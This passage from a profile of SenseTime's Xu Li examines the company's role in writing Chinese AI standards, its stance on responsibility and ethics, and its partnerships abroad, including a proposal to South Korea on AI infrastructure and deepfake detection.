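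A later standard shows the commercial benefit more clearly. SenseTime led the drafting of China's first national standard for customer-service "digital humans", computer-generated figures that answer customers' questions. In its announcement, SenseTime said its own product "fully complies" and listed banks and telephone companies that use it.

Officials need companies' expertise, and a group of 27 firms, some of them competitors, is harder for one member to dominate. But a committee made up entirely of companies can agree on rules that suit all of them and not the public. IAPP's *Researchers China using surveillance firms to create facial recognition standards* summarises research by IPVM, a group that studies the surveillance industry. IPVM found that surveillance firms had helped to write Chinese standards under which camera systems could sort people by skin colour and ethnicity. The summary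 doesn't name SenseTime, so it shows a risk of letting companies write standards but isn't evidence of what SenseTime did.

Leading the group also weakened SenseTime's claim that it was not responsible for how customers used its technology. Barrett reported in 2018 that the company justified this claim by saying it was a supplier, not a rule-maker, but a year later it was helping to make the rules. Xu told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that technology is neither good nor bad, but that the rules built on it determine what products companies make, 央视财经 reported. By that standard, SenseTime shares responsibility for the products that result from the rules it helps write.

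SenseTime's 2021 ethics report *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* ("A Balanced-Development View of AI Ethics") gives some idea of the company's priorities. One heading calls for "agile governance", much as Xu did that month. Another describes the right to development as the greatest social responsibility and human right. If development comes first, a rule that slows it needs an unusually strong justification.

Xu was talking about industry regulation and data security in these statements, not about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. His timing argument would be much weaker if applied to catastrophic risks, because it assumes that regulators can still correct the direction afterwards.

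### Partners abroad and standards at home

Xu Li does not appear in the speaker list for the World Economic Forum's *A Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) or in Fan and Zhang's *Generative AI safety prioritized* (2024), a report on AI at that year's Summer Davos. No appearance by him at the event has been traced, so his views on cooperation have to come from other sources.

Tang told Reuters in 2017 that SenseTime hoped to open an American research unit as early as 2018, and an alliance with MIT went on to fund 27 research projects there. After the 2019 blacklisting, MIT said it would review the relationship. Xu told Bloomberg in 2021 that the listing "has no basis" but had hurt SenseTime's expansion abroad, because the company had to spend more time explaining the export controls. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Hawkins that by decoupling, the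 United States risked losing sight of what China could do.

Since then, Xu has mostly pursued cooperation with other countries. The 2019 expansion in Singapore was an early example. In 2018 he said that SenseTime's overseas revenue came from non-government customers, but the company began selling city systems abroad in 2019. By mid-2021, it served Singapore, Dubai, Riyadh and Kuala Lumpur.

In June 2023 Xu took part in a China-Germany economic forum in Berlin, which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, also attended. SenseTime (2023) said that he exchanged ideas with more than 30 Chinese and German entrepreneurs, but did not quote him. The visit shows that he had a role in China's business diplomacy, but it reveals little about his opinions.

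He made a more specific proposal in Beijing, probably in 2026, when he and other Chinese technology executives met South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok. He said that South Korea was strong in semiconductors, storage and energy engineering, that SenseTime knew how to run AI data centres and schedule their work, and that together they could build more efficient infrastructure for customers worldwide. According to SenseTime, he added that cooperation across borders did not "have to start with building a model together". He also suggested that the two countries develop a shared approach to verifying identities, detecting deepfakes and labelling AI-made content.

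This sounds very different from what he said at a 2017 summit in Shanghai that senior officials attended. Shine's *Thinking smart with artificial intelligence* reported that he wanted to help define China's own AI standards instead of piggybacking on other countries' work. He said AI could not really change the whole economy unless China had its own core system and standards.

The two positions are fairly compatible on technology. Xu's offer to South Korea focused on chips, power and data centres and left model-building for later, so each country could keep control of its own models while trading the equipment and skills to run them. A company that fears Washington will cut it off has good reason to want both its own core system and several foreign suppliers. The arrangement still leaves SenseTime dependent on others for hardware, and a South Korean partner would have to consider whether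 American export rules allowed the sale.

Standards are harder to reconcile. In 2018, a year after the Shanghai speech, Xu told the South China Morning Post that it didn't matter whether the United States or China wrote AI standards "as long as there is a set of standards to follow", and that each country could adapt them. But when SenseTime announced the digital-human standard, it promised to promote Chinese standards around the world. Countries can buy memory chips from South Korea and data-centre software from China without much conflict, but to share a test for deepfakes they would have to agree on what counts as passing. Xu did not say in his proposal to Kim who would write the test.
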